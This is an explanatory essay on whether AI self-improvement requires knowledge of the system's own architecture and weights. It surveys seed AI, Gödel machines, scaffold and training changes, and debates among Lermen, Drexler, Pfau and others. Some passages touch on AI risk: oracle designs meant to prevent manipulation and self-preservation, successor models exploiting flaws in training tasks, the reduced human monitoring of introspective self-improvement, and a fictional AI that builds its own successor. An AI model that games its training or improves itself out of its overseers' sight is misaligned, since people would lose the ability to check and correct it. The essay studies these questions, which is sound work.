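# Whether AI Self-Improvement Requires Detailed Knowledge of One's Own Architecture and Weights

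## What self-improvement changes, and what a system could know about itself

Self-improvement in AI means a system raising its own capability, or that of its successor, by changing the software around it, the process that trains it, or the network at its core. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" that would begin once machines could design better machines. Later writers used "seed AI" for a program that would start such an explosion by understanding and rewriting itself. Some forms of self-improvement are now ordinary engineering. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on systems that take part in their own improvement, 74% of them from 2026.

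Researchers disagree about what an AI must know about itself to improve itself. Some hold that it must understand its own workings, and that language models cannot improve themselves because they cannot see their own parameters. Others hold that general skill at machine learning is enough if the system can access its own files, logs and test results. Both claims are hard to assess without specifying which part of the system changes and which facts about itself the system needs to make that change.

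### How developers make and run a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns the tokens into numbers and passes them through layers of simple units. Every connection between units has a strength, called a weight or parameter. An algorithm sets the weights during training, so engineers don't pick the individual values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, describes training as a long series of corrections in which the algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes a mistake, so that it does better.

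The architecture is the fixed plan of the network: its layers, their sizes and how they connect. Most leading models use a plan called the transformer, in which an "attention" mechanism helps the network focus on the relevant parts of its input. Such a plan is short. In *ArchSpace* (2026), a paper on keeping records of architecture research, one row of a table sums up a small model in the style of Olmo 3, an openly published model family. It has 24 layers, a width of 1,536 (how many numbers stand for each token between layers), an inner width of 5,632, and 1,157,776,896 weights. The last figure follows from the others. With L layers, width d, inner width f and a vocabulary of V tokens (100,352 here, as the row's totals imply), the count is

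L × (4d² + 3df + 4d) + d + 2Vd.

The term 4d² counts the numbers in four square grids that each layer uses for attention, and 3df counts those in three larger grids used in the processing step after attention. The terms 4d and d count scaling factors. The last term counts the entries in two tables, one that turns tokens into numbers and one that turns numbers back into scores for tokens. A few figures therefore determine the exact number of weights in the network, but not their values.

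The values of a model's weights come from the training pipeline, which consists of code, data, settings and hardware. Few developers publish theirs in full. The Allen Institute for AI did so for Olmo 3, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps for the version with 32 billion weights. The team first trained the network on 5.5 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then on another 100 billion that included long documents. In post-training, the network learned from worked examples, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and earns a reward for good answers. The whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, and the team estimates the cost at $2.75 million. Leading systems cost far more. According to the *International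 AI Safety Report 2026*, building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

After training, the weights stay fixed until someone changes them. The model processes an input by computing activations, temporary values that depend on both the weights and the input. By itself, the model keeps nothing from one task to the next. To make it an agent, developers surround it with a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives it prompts, tools and memory. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) represent an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. The pair excludes X, the state of a task in progress, such as stored activations and half-finished plans, which usually disappears when the task ends.

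Their definition counts only a lasting change to θ or Σ as self-improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any gain a model makes from feedback while in use, but it also distinguishes lasting changes from temporary gains. A model that gets a better answer by reasoning for longer or sampling more attempts has used more computation, and it is typically the same model afterwards.

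### What a system can change

Self-improvement can change six things: the scaffold, the training data and code, the low-level code that runs the arithmetic, the architecture, the weights, and a successor the system trains from scratch.

The scaffold is the easiest part to access because it consists of text and ordinary code outside the network. An agent with permission to edit files can read and rewrite its own prompts and control program, which Chen and colleagues call the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. Ren and colleagues say scaffold changes are usually faster to make and easier to undo than changes to the weights. Many self-improving agents change only the scaffold. For example, one group of systems evolves an agent's source code by generating variants and keeping the highest scorers, while the model stays fixed. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that revises its scaffold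 from one generation to the next and also trains its model's weights by reinforcement learning.

Changes to training data and code affect the weights only indirectly. The system writes practice problems, grades answers or adjusts a setting such as the learning rate (how far each correction moves the weights), and a standard training algorithm then computes the new weights. Ren and colleagues treat this as a distinct mode of self-improvement, in which the agent's behaviour shapes the data that determine its future weights.

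Someone can also change the weights directly by overwriting numbers in the file that holds them. For a targeted edit, they must decide which numbers to change and by how much, whereas in training the algorithm decides this. Cruder operations, such as merging models, don't require that decision. Ettinger and colleagues ran one stage of Olmo 3's training twice in parallel, merged the resulting models, and used test scores to decide which version to keep. The methods that Niu and colleagues survey fall between editing and full retraining, and continue to train a model while it is in use. Some update every weight, while others update only a small set, such as the scaling factors between layers or added weights called an adapter. The training signal can be as simple as the model's confidence in its predictions.

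Changes to low-level code, by contrast, affect how fast the chips produce the network's answers but not the answers themselves, apart from rounding. Speed still matters for capability, because a developer can use the saved computing time for more training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives each new model some code that trains a small network and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The small network is not Claude, so the result measures skill with training code in general.

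A second case involves moving Claude to chips from a new supplier, AMD, which Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown described in a video for investors transcribed by the blogger Simon Willison (2026). Brown said such a move used to take dozens of engineers several months, but Mythos, itself a Claude model, did it in three days with almost no human help. Mythos wrote or adapted nearly all of the kernels, the small programs that carry out a network's arithmetic on a particular chip.

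Changing an architecture is difficult because weights are made for a particular plan. If an engineer widens the small network described above from 1,536 to 2,048, every grid in it has the wrong shape, and the old weights no longer fit without some conversion. Some changes are milder. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues doubled the length of text the network handles during the main part of training, from 4,096 tokens to 8,192, and limited three of every four layers to looking back over the last 4,096. Developers usually test a new plan by training a new network on it.

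Training a successor from scratch can combine a new plan, new data and new code. Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for the complete form of this route, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement, and says that the field has not reached it. The older system need not change. Its successor starts with fresh weights and inherits only what the pipeline passes on: code, settings, and perhaps text that the older model wrote. The successor could be more capable without inheriting the older system's goals.

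All six changes need some measure of "better", and Chen and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of self-improvement. The measure may be a test suite, a proof checker, a human rater or another model acting as judge. Its result is one of several different kinds of fact that a system might know about itself.

### Four kinds of self-specific knowledge

Self-specific knowledge is knowledge that is true of one particular system but not of similar systems in general. For example, a system has self-specific knowledge if it knows that its own network has 24 layers, whereas the fact that transformers use attention is general knowledge found in any machine learning textbook. Saying that a system "knows" a fact here means only that it can state the fact correctly or act on it.

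*The design specification* covers the architecture and the main settings of the training pipeline, and it fits on a page. Ettinger and colleagues put the architecture, training settings and hardware arrangements of Olmo 3 into three appendix tables. The training data also helps determine the weights, but it runs to trillions of tokens.

Knowing *what the weights do* means knowing the network's mechanisms, such as which parts store a given fact or carry out a given step of a calculation. Anyone can download the larger Olmo 3 model, a file of about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but nothing in the file labels any number with its purpose. Interpretability research tries to work out what a network's weights and activations do.

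*How the system tends to behave* covers its success rates, habits and typical mistakes. One learns these by running the system and counting how often each result occurs. The Olmo 3.1 Think model scores 96.2 on competition mathematics problems and 30.9 on PopQA, a test of factual recall. Someone who wanted to improve the model could learn from these scores where it is weak, without looking at its weights.

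*The internal state at this moment* consists of the activations the network computes while processing the current input, which change with every token. The execution state X that Ren and colleagues describe includes both stored activations and any plan the agent has written down. The plan is much easier to read because it is plain text that the agent can look at again, while the activations are just numbers. A system might learn about its activations from instruments that record them, or by introspection, which means reporting on its own internal states through a process that depends on them.

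A person can easily have one of these kinds of knowledge and lack another. The engineers who trained a model know its specification but may have little idea how it does arithmetic. A customer who has used it daily for a year can predict its mistakes without knowing how many layers it has.

### Knowledge held in advance and knowledge looked up

A system can have a fact before a task begins, or be able to find it during the task. A language model has a fact in advance if training left it in the weights or the scaffold puts it into the prompt. It can find a fact during the task if it has empirical access, which means it can read files such as configurations and logs, run and alter a model, and measure the result.

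A system's access to information about itself depends on its circumstances as much as on the model. An agent that runs on Olmo 3 and can browse the web could fetch its own architecture tables, training code, training data and logs, because the Allen Institute has published them. An agent that runs on a closed commercial model can't look up the same details, however capable it is, unless the company gives it access.

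Anthropic recounts an incident that shows how much a system can learn by looking things up. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of the company's training jobs, and neither Claude nor the engineer who gave it the task knew the cause at the start. The engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

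Knowledge of this sort does not involve privileged access, because a person or a rival company's model could have found the same flag in the same logs. A system has privileged access only when it knows something about itself that an equally well-equipped outsider with the same evidence could not work out.

### Proposals for systems without self-knowledge

If self-improvement required self-knowledge, withholding that knowledge would be a safety measure, because a developer could build a very capable system and expect it not to improve itself. Two proposals from the safety literature seem at first to support this approach.

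*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a 2019 essay by Steven Byrnes, proposes an oracle that only answers questions and has no concept of "me" in its model of the world. It learns by predicting missing pieces of data. To find a cure for cancer, its users would ask for the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years. The oracle might learn from the news that an AI project is running on a supercomputer in Mexico, but it would not conclude that it is that project. Byrnes expects this design to rule out manipulation and self-preservation but not self-improvement, which he lists among the oracle's abilities. Users could describe the oracle to itself in the third person and ask how scientists might improve this type of system. They could even give it a recording of its own calculations. The oracle could therefore know a good deal about itself without recognizing that the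 knowledge is about itself. A commenter objected that nobody knows how to build such an oracle, since a system that predicts the world does better if it knows that it affects the world. Byrnes withdrew one of his examples and described the essay as brainstorming.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes a proposal called "STEM AI", in which developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to check that it is not thinking about anything else. The aim is to keep it from modelling people, because a system without a detailed picture of human behaviour is less able to deceive anyone. The restriction would presumably also exclude facts about the model's own hardware and training, but Hubinger does not make that the purpose, and his account of STEM AI does not discuss self-improvement.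 The closest he comes is to warn that a model confined to its sandbox could still create other models that are not confined, and that technology from a STEM AI might make advanced AI much easier to build.

So neither author presents an AI's ignorance of itself as a barrier to self-improvement, and Byrnes expects the opposite. Anthropic has tried restricting its models' skill instead of their self-knowledge. In June 2026 Willison quoted the documentation for two new Claude models, in which the company noted "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development" and announced hidden limits on Claude's usefulness for frontier model development, such as building training pipelines or designing AI chips. The company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It backed down after an outcry from researchers.

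## The arguments for and against needing self-understanding

The case that a language model cannot improve itself without understanding itself has three premises:

1. To improve a system, one must know which part of it to change and how.
2. That knowledge is self-specific. It concerns how this particular system works, so general machine-learning skill does not supply it.
3. Language models lack that knowledge about themselves.

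If all three are true, language models cannot improve themselves in the strong sense of redesigning their own thinking based on an understanding of how it works. They might still help build better models in other ways, as proponents of this argument accept.

The argument works only if all three premises are true under the same sense of "know". Suppose an engineer changes a training setting, retrains a model and finds that the new version scores higher. In a weak sense, the engineer now knows which setting to change and in which direction. If that counts as knowing what to change, premises 1 and 2 are easy to accept, but premise 3 is false of any model that can run the same test. In a stronger sense, the engineer must also know why the change helps, in terms of what the network's weights do. Premise 3 is then much more plausible, but premise 1 becomes doubtful, because people seem to improve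 networks without such knowledge.

Premise 3 must also cover knowledge that a model could look up during a task.

### Seed AI and coordinated changes

Self-understanding was central to the idea of seed AI. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) defined a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Programmers would write a primitive but complete mind, which would use whatever intelligence it had to help build the rest.

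Yudkowsky's case for understanding starts from a limit of evolution. Evolution tries random changes and keeps those that help immediately, so it rarely finds two changes that help together but do harm separately. His example is the genetic code, in which 64 three-letter "codons" stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Giving a spare codon a new meaning would widen the range of possible proteins, but it would also corrupt every gene that already used the codon unless millions of other changes happened simultaneously. An engineer who understood the system could plan all the changes together.

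Chance is unlikely to produce something with many parts that depend on each other. In a simplified example, Yudkowsky imagines five independent genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, each present in 20% of a population. Only 1 in 3,125 individuals (0.2⁵) would have a complete eye.

Yudkowsky also describes four stages in an AI's understanding of code. At the first, the AI can rewrite code without changing the algorithm, as a compiler does to make a program run faster. At the second, it understands what a piece of code is for, so it can replace one algorithm with another that does the same job. At the third, it can connect a simple measure of usefulness, such as how quickly it recalls a concept, to the algorithm responsible, and so can invent and test new algorithms. At the fourth, it can connect a general theory of intelligence to its view of its own thinking, and both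 to its source code and stored data. It could then invent a new mental process and fit it into the rest of the system. He adds that an AI that can invent algorithms will not necessarily invent better ones than its programmers did.

In 2002, no AI could reach the second stage. Current coding models routinely do that kind of rewriting, and they also write and test new training methods, which resembles the third stage. The fourth stage is much harder for a neural network to reach than for the AI Yudkowsky had in mind, because a network's code is short and almost everything it has learned is stored in its weights.

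Yudkowsky's paper supports the three premises less firmly than one might expect. He thinks a young seed AI would have to work on small parts of itself, using simple measures of success from its programmers. But he says a weak AI would have the same trouble with any complex system, so the problem isn't specific to self-understanding. If so, self-understanding is one use of a general skill, and a sufficiently capable AI engineer could learn the facts specific to itself by study. Yudkowsky also doesn't treat understanding as strictly necessary, since evolution produced human intelligence without it, though very slowly. His argument is better evidence that understanding makes improvement more efficient and opens up designs that small steps would miss than that improvement requires it.

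Yudkowsky also distinguishes weak from strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, an improver of roughly constant intelligence works on a growing pool of material. Human culture is an example, because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to gain while human brains stay much the same. In strong self-improvement, the gains also make the improver more intelligent. His example is a mind with access to its own source code. A series of language models, each training a better successor, would also seem to fit this definition, even if none of them knew what its weights did.

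### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) made self-description a formal requirement. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program with two parts. One part acts in the world and could be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs about the whole program, including itself.

The machine starts with a set of axioms. They describe how its hardware changes its memory from one step to the next, its own initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and the rewards and costs of what happens. They also define a utility function, u, which states the machine's goal. Typically, u is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

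u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the complete state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, t is the current step, T is the machine's last step, and r is the reward at each step. E is the expected value given s and Env.

The proof searcher looks for a replacement program, called switchprog, together with a proof that switching to it is worthwhile. The machine hands control to switchprog at time t₁ only if it has proved that

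u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)].

The switchbit is a single bit of memory that determines whether the machine runs the replacement (1) or continues with its present program (0). The symbol ⊕ means "the state s, but with the switchbit set to this value". So the machine must prove that it can expect more reward from switching than from continuing.

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching for other replacements, so the right-hand side of the inequality already includes the value of anything better it might find later. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that, if the axioms are consistent, every switch is globally optimal, meaning that running this replacement now has higher utility than waiting for another. A relaxed version replaces > with ≥, which lets the machine switch as soon as it can prove that doing so will not make things worse.

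The machine knows a great deal about itself. It holds a full description of its own initial code, which is not circular, because a program can contain a routine that prints the program. It can also read parts of its memory as it runs and use the readings as theorems, but this has limits because reading changes some of the values, such as the pointer that tracks which instruction comes next. The axioms don't cover why any part of the code works well. The machine has to work that out by general logic, and often it needs only a small part of the answer. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine may be able to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is worth the small effort of making the change, without calculating how much reward either choice would bring.

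The machine's guarantee requires it to skip every improvement that it cannot prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, and many proofs that do exist would take more time or memory than a real machine has. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry anyone, because where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". But engineers regularly keep a change because it did well in tests, without proof that it will keep helping. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later coding agent, also uses test scores instead of proof.

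The Gödel machine therefore supports a narrower conclusion than premise 1, which is that a system needs a precise description of itself if each change must be guaranteed to work beforehand. That guarantee is unnecessary if some failed changes are acceptable. A developer could give a language model a copy of its own weights, but it would still be hard to prove anything useful about future reward from billions of unlabelled numbers.

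### The argument applied to neural networks

Simon Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects to using "recursive self-improvement" for any AI that automates AI research. He reserves the term for an AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running, a definition he takes from Yudkowsky's 2008 writing. He argues that current systems have no special insight into their own opaque workings. Automated research might consist mostly of selecting data, tuning settings and improving training tasks to raise test scores, which is also what human researchers do.

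Lermen's example is a model that finds its working memory too small for research. In true self-improvement, the model would edit its working memory directly. A model that does not understand its own network might recognise the same weakness without knowing how to correct it. Lermen expects this to slow the cycle of improvement and make it easier to derail. For instance, a new generation of models might learn to exploit flaws in training tasks that a less capable generation designed. He adds that an AI that understands its own workings might also find it easier to keep its goals unchanged.

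This is an argument for premises 2 and 3, but Lermen still expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially. He also thinks self-improvement in the narrow sense will probably arrive eventually, perhaps after automated researchers discover architectures that are easier to interpret.

In an April 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod made a related argument, asking whether recursive self-improvement was relevant to deep learning at all. A seed AI was supposed to have well-organised code that it could read and correct. In large networks, a search-like training process selects the weights instead, and the result does not by default divide into neat modules. DragonGod doubted that even advanced interpretability tools would let anyone edit a network the way programmers edit well-written software. DragonGod allowed that AI might help train better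 AI in a feedback loop, but each round would require a new and expensive training run.

DragonGod's argument applies even to an AI that can read all of its own weights. If a network doesn't divide neatly into parts, neither the AI nor anyone else might be able to work out from the weights which part to change. DragonGod expected AI to become dangerously capable long before it could break its own network down into understandable pieces, but acknowledged having little technical knowledge of machine learning and holding several of these views without much confidence.

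A commenter on the post described the difficulty more precisely. Classic self-improvement relies on separating code, which is fairly simple, from data, which may be endlessly complicated. A programmer can improve a sorting algorithm without looking at the lists it will sort. In a trained network, the same weights hold both the procedures and the facts. On this view, speed would be the easiest thing to improve, since making the network faster leaves its thinking unchanged.

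### Improving a network without understanding it

Human engineers are the main counterexample to premise 1. They have improved neural networks for decades while knowing little about what most of the weights do. DragonGod's own post contains a good example, handwritten digit recognition. As far as DragonGod knew, nobody could write a program by hand that did this with high accuracy, but engineers can produce one by training a network.

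The training algorithm can improve a network without anyone having to know what any weight is for. For each weight, it calculates how much the network's error would change if that weight moved slightly. It then moves all the weights a little in directions that reduce the error. In this way it determines which part to change and how, the question in premise 1, billions of times.

The comparison with evolution is also imperfect, because evolution selects among random changes, whereas training calculates the direction in which to change every weight at once. But like evolution, training proceeds by small steps, each of which usually has to help right away, so it could still miss a redesign whose parts are useful only in combination.

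Much of the progress in training methods needed no knowledge of particular weights either. Drexler's essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives examples that relied on general machine-learning skill. Deep learning practitioners once derived by hand the formulas for adjusting the weights in each family of models, until software such as Theano automated this work and opened the field to many more people. Better methods for choosing training settings often require a tenth of the resources needed to test every combination on a grid, or less. One reader of Lermen's essay concluded that progress comes from more computing power, human research and experiments, while transparency and direct editing have brought poor returns so far, and asked why that should change.

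A defender of premise 1 can reply that engineers may have found the improvements that are easy to find by experiment and missed others that would be obvious to someone who understood the network. The engineers also used enormous amounts of computing power. These are fair points, but they concern which improvements can be found without self-understanding and how much computing power that takes, rather than whether improvement is possible at all.

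Jacob Pfau, in *Examining intuitions around discontinuity driven by recursive self improvement (RSI)*, doubts even the claim about cost. He supposes that the AI has rich access to its own internals and the tools to modify them, which premise 3 denies. The AI still has to search an enormous space of possible changes. It must also solve credit assignment, which means working out which of its parts contributed to a good or bad result. Any learning method faces these two problems, and being able to see the parts does not solve either of them.

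Pfau describes the likely gain using scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the computing power used to develop it. In simple form, error = a × C^(−b), where C is computing power and a and b are constants. The exponent b determines how quickly error falls with each doubling of C, and a sets the overall level of error. Pfau sees no reason to expect introspection to do more than modestly reduce a.

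He also considers whether an AI could benefit from using knowledge of its own weaknesses to choose what to practise. It may be able to predict which questions it can already answer, but he expects only a minor speed-up from that. To gain much more, it would have to search a vast range of possible problems and recognise the few that would develop a general ability. Long-term planning is especially hard to practise because situations where very long plans matter are rare and the results take a long time to arrive.

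Pfau's comparison with people is less convincing. He points out that human introspection is far too weak to tell anyone which neurons to edit, even if surgeons had tools for clean edits. This is true of people, but Yudkowsky lists better low-level introspection among the advantages an artificial mind might have over a human one. An AI that knew which mechanism had caused a mistake would already have solved much of the credit-assignment problem for that mistake. Pfau's argument is therefore strong against the claim that access to one's own weights is enough, but weaker against the claim that understanding them in detail is valuable. He also says that it does not address rapid progress that might come from large numbers of automated researchers.

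### Improving the training process or a separate successor

Another reply accepts that one must know what to change but disputes where that knowledge is found. A commenter on DragonGod's post compared a network's weights to compiled code, the machine instructions that a computer produces from a program. Programmers rarely edit compiled code. They edit the readable source code and compile it again. In deep learning, the commenter argued, the source is the code that defines the architecture, collects the data, trains the network and runs the finished network. A language model that can improve this code does not need to understand the weights.

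This directly challenges premise 2. Training code is manageable in length and mostly general. A model that had never seen its own training code could read it like any other code and apply what it knows about training networks of the same type.

The comparison fails in two ways. Compiling a program may take seconds, whereas training Olmo 3 took weeks and cost millions of dollars. Programmers can also usually predict what an edit to source code will do, because the compiler preserves the code's meaning, but engineers often discover the effects of a change to training code only by training a network and testing it. The model therefore has to run experiments, even though it doesn't have to understand its weights.

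DragonGod had a different reason to doubt that improving the source would achieve much, expecting each increase in computing power to add less intelligence than the one before, however good the algorithms. Another commenter replied that people learn with far less data and energy than AI does, so some method must allow large gains. This disagreement is about the size of the gains from better algorithms, which does not depend on a model's knowledge of its own weights.

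In "Self-improvement without self-modification", a post listed on LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* page, Stuart Armstrong questioned whether an AI has to modify itself to improve. He argued that it would not need access to all of its own code, because it could improve in other ways, such as creating sub-agents to work for it or changing only part of itself. An AI that builds and uses a faster planning program becomes more capable without understanding or changing the rest of its mind. It would need to know what it was bad at, which it could learn from its record of failures, and how to build good planning programs, which is a general skill.

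Eric Drexler took this idea furthest in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that the most direct path to an intelligence explosion was to automate AI research and development, and that self-transforming agents had "no natural role" in it. AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips. None of them requires an AI that can do everything, or requires the AI doing the work to be the one that benefits. Such a research system might produce a self-modifying agent, but it would not need one as a component.

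Drexler suspects that the emphasis on self-modification comes from thinking about people. A person's brain is sealed inside the skull, so it seems natural to distinguish learning to program from programming a machine. With software, the distinction matters much less. Developing a new capability means building a system that has it, and the builder need not change. Drexler also gives practical reasons to work this way. Developers can pool data from many copies of a system, use it to train an improved version in one place, and test that version before releasing it.

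Drexler also argues that putting self-improvement inside a single agent would not make it simpler. The agent would still have to do everything that automated AI research does. Drawing a boundary around the work "does not simplify its contents", and requiring all of it to fit inside one autonomous system makes the engineering harder. Any AI skilled enough to redesign itself would also come after less capable systems with some of the same skills, and Drexler expects developers to have already used those systems for ordinary AI research.

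This reply changes what premise 2 is about. If one system improves another, the first needs facts about the second, and it gets them from files, instruments and tests, as human engineers do. In his later essay, Drexler describes AI progress as a distributed process in which specialised tools speed up research that then produces better tools. Language models now do more of this work than he anticipated in 2019, so a single model might carry out many of the tasks he wanted to keep separate. It would still be working from code and test results, even if it was improving its own successor.

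Models of the economics of AI progress often leave out self-knowledge. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the simplest version of recursive self-improvement starts once AI can fully automate AI research. Better algorithms make it possible to run more AI researchers on the same computers, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Epoch AI examines the obstacle of getting many agents to work productively at the same time, a version of which human research teams also face.

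### Two meanings of self-improvement

Some of the disagreement is about words. The forum post *Introspective RSI vs Extrospective RSI* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) distinguishes two processes that writers often confuse. In introspective self-improvement, an AI analyses and modifies its own thinking, with privileged access both to observe it and to change it. In extrospective self-improvement, AIs read papers, form hypotheses, write code, run experiments and analyse the results, as human researchers do now. In the extrospective case, the thinking that produces the improvement happens in a different entity from the thinking that is improved.

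The post expects the two processes to differ in several ways that matter for safety and for the pace of progress:

| | Introspective | Extrospective |
|---|---|---|
| What people can monitor | Little, because the analysis happens inside the system | More, because information passes between systems |
| Time for each round | Possibly shorter | Possibly longer |
| Working in parallel | Probably harder | Easier, because the work is distributed |
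| Sharing the gains | May fail even between copies of one model | Easier between models and companies |
| Untried ideas | Perhaps many, because the method is new | Perhaps fewer, because people have already searched |
| How it would begin | Perhaps suddenly | Gradually, as AIs take over human tasks |

These are predictions, and commenters questioned whether introspective self-improvement is a distinct process. One pointed out that when a language model reasons about its own reasoning, the text passes through the same unchanged network as any other text. A model might notice a bad habit and avoid it for the rest of a task, but a lasting improvement would still require the usual tools.

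In the same discussion, the post's author and a commenter disagreed about whether self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself, counts as recursive self-improvement, though they agreed on how it works. The author did not count it if a training algorithm simply used the resulting data to update the weights. The commenter did, because the process feeds back on itself and needs no outside training data, and cited the success of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go this way.

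The distinction between introspective and extrospective also leaves out a case that matters for premise 2. An AI could gain detailed knowledge of itself without any privileged access by using interpretability tools to study a copy of its own weights. A commenter on the post mentioned *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a system called Agent-4 studies interpretability until it understands its own cognition and can create its successor. If an AI can reach self-understanding through research in this way, poor introspection would not prevent it from improving itself, even in Lermen's strong sense.

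The two camps mean different things by the "self" in self-improvement. Lermen means a single running AI, which must improve by understanding its own algorithm, while Drexler means AI technology as a whole. Good's 1966 definition is closer to Drexler's, since it requires only that machines design better machines. One participant in the forum discussion *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* suggested a continuum, noting that some people already see an early, partial form of recursive self-improvement in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, because it writes most of the code that goes into improving it.

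Company statements show the same uncertainty over the term. Béchard's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in October 2025 that the field had not reached "self-improving AI" but had reached AI that improves parts of the next AI with increasing autonomy. His distinction depends on how much of the work AI does without people. A system could pass that test by automating the entire research process and still fail Lermen's test because it didn't understand what its weights did.

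If self-understanding is part of the definition of self-improvement, premise 1 is true by definition and the conclusion implies little about what AI can achieve. Lermen avoids this by tying the term "self-improvement" to a prediction. He thinks self-improvement with self-transparency would very probably lead to an extremely fast rise in capability, while the outcome of automated research without it is harder to predict. That prediction could be wrong, so the dispute is about more than a definition.

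### Evidence that would bear on each premise

Improvements that trial and error keeps missing, but that understanding the network makes possible, would be evidence for premise 1. The best candidates are changes that work only in combination, because Yudkowsky based his case on them. A fair experiment would give two groups of agents the same model and computing budget, but give only one group an accurate account of what parts of the network do. If the informed group improved the model much further, understanding would be at least a large advantage. If both groups did equally well, the premise would be doubtful. Agents that know nothing about the weights already make ordinary improvements, which counts against a strict version of the premise but doesn't show how much improvement they miss.

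Premise 2 concerns the kind of knowledge an improver uses, so one way to test it is to try the improvement on other models. If an agent develops a training method on one model and it works just as well on others, the gain did not depend on facts peculiar to the original model. Researchers could also ask an agent to improve either its own model or a similar one, with the same access to both. If it consistently did better on its own model, that would suggest it already knew something useful about itself. Agents also use logs and test scores, which are facts about a particular system. But anyone with the same access can read them, so their use does not show that an improver needs more than general skill and empirical access.

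For premise 3, researchers need to test both what a model already knows about itself and what it can find out. They can test whether it predicts its own behaviour better than another model that has studied the same record of that behaviour. They can also alter its activations or weights and see whether it notices. Poor results would show that its introspection is weak, but the premise also requires that the model fail even with a copy of its weights, interpretability tools and time to experiment. The most direct evidence against the premise would be a model that found a mechanism in its own network and correctly predicted the effect of a particular edit before making it.

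## Why a language model holds no readable copy of its own weights

The claim that language models lack self-knowledge is easiest to defend when taken most literally, to mean that a model cannot recite its own weights. Ordinary language models cannot do this because of how they compute, how much they can store and how developers train them.

### How weights act on an input

Suppose a user types "The capital of France is". The network looks up a row of numbers for each token in a table, and these rows are the first activations. Each layer then computes new activations from the previous ones. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, then a second step processes each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the network uses the final token's numbers to score every token in its vocabulary, and "Paris" should score highly. A program uses the scores to pick a token,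 adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass.

Most of the arithmetic repeats one operation, which Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, write for a simple network as

y = σ(Wx + b).

Here x is the list of incoming activations, W is a grid of weights, b is a short list of further weights, σ is a simple function and y is the list of outgoing activations. Without b and σ, a grid with the rows (2, −1) and (0, 3) turns the incoming activations 1 and 2 into 2×1 − 1×2 = 0 and 0×1 + 3×2 = 6. The next layer receives 0 and 6 but not the grid. Those two numbers don't determine the grid either, because a grid with the rows (4, −2) and (2, 2) gives the same result.

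The weights therefore shape every answer without being part of the network's input. The lookup table is a partial exception, since a token's row in that table consists of weights and goes straight into the first layer. But the later layers use those numbers to represent the token, and ordinary training never rewards the model for writing them out as digits. The training text couldn't contain the digits of the final weights, because those weights don't exist until training ends.

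An engineer could recover the small grid above by feeding it chosen inputs. The input (1, 0) returns its first column and (0, 1) its second. A language model in normal use has no such control over what reaches its inner layers. Its activations do carry traces of its weights, and researchers have run experiments to test whether a model can report anything about its activations.

### Storing a second copy

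A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes. To reproduce its weights from memory, it would have to store those 16 gigabytes of information in the same 8 billion weights it uses for everything else.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a network can store. The researchers trained small networks on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so a network can predict them only by memorising them. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits of information (2¹¹ = 2,048), and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704 bits. The researchers then calculated how many bits someone would still need to write down the data with the trained network's help, and subtracted this from the data's total to find how much the network had memorised. As they enlarged the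 dataset, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

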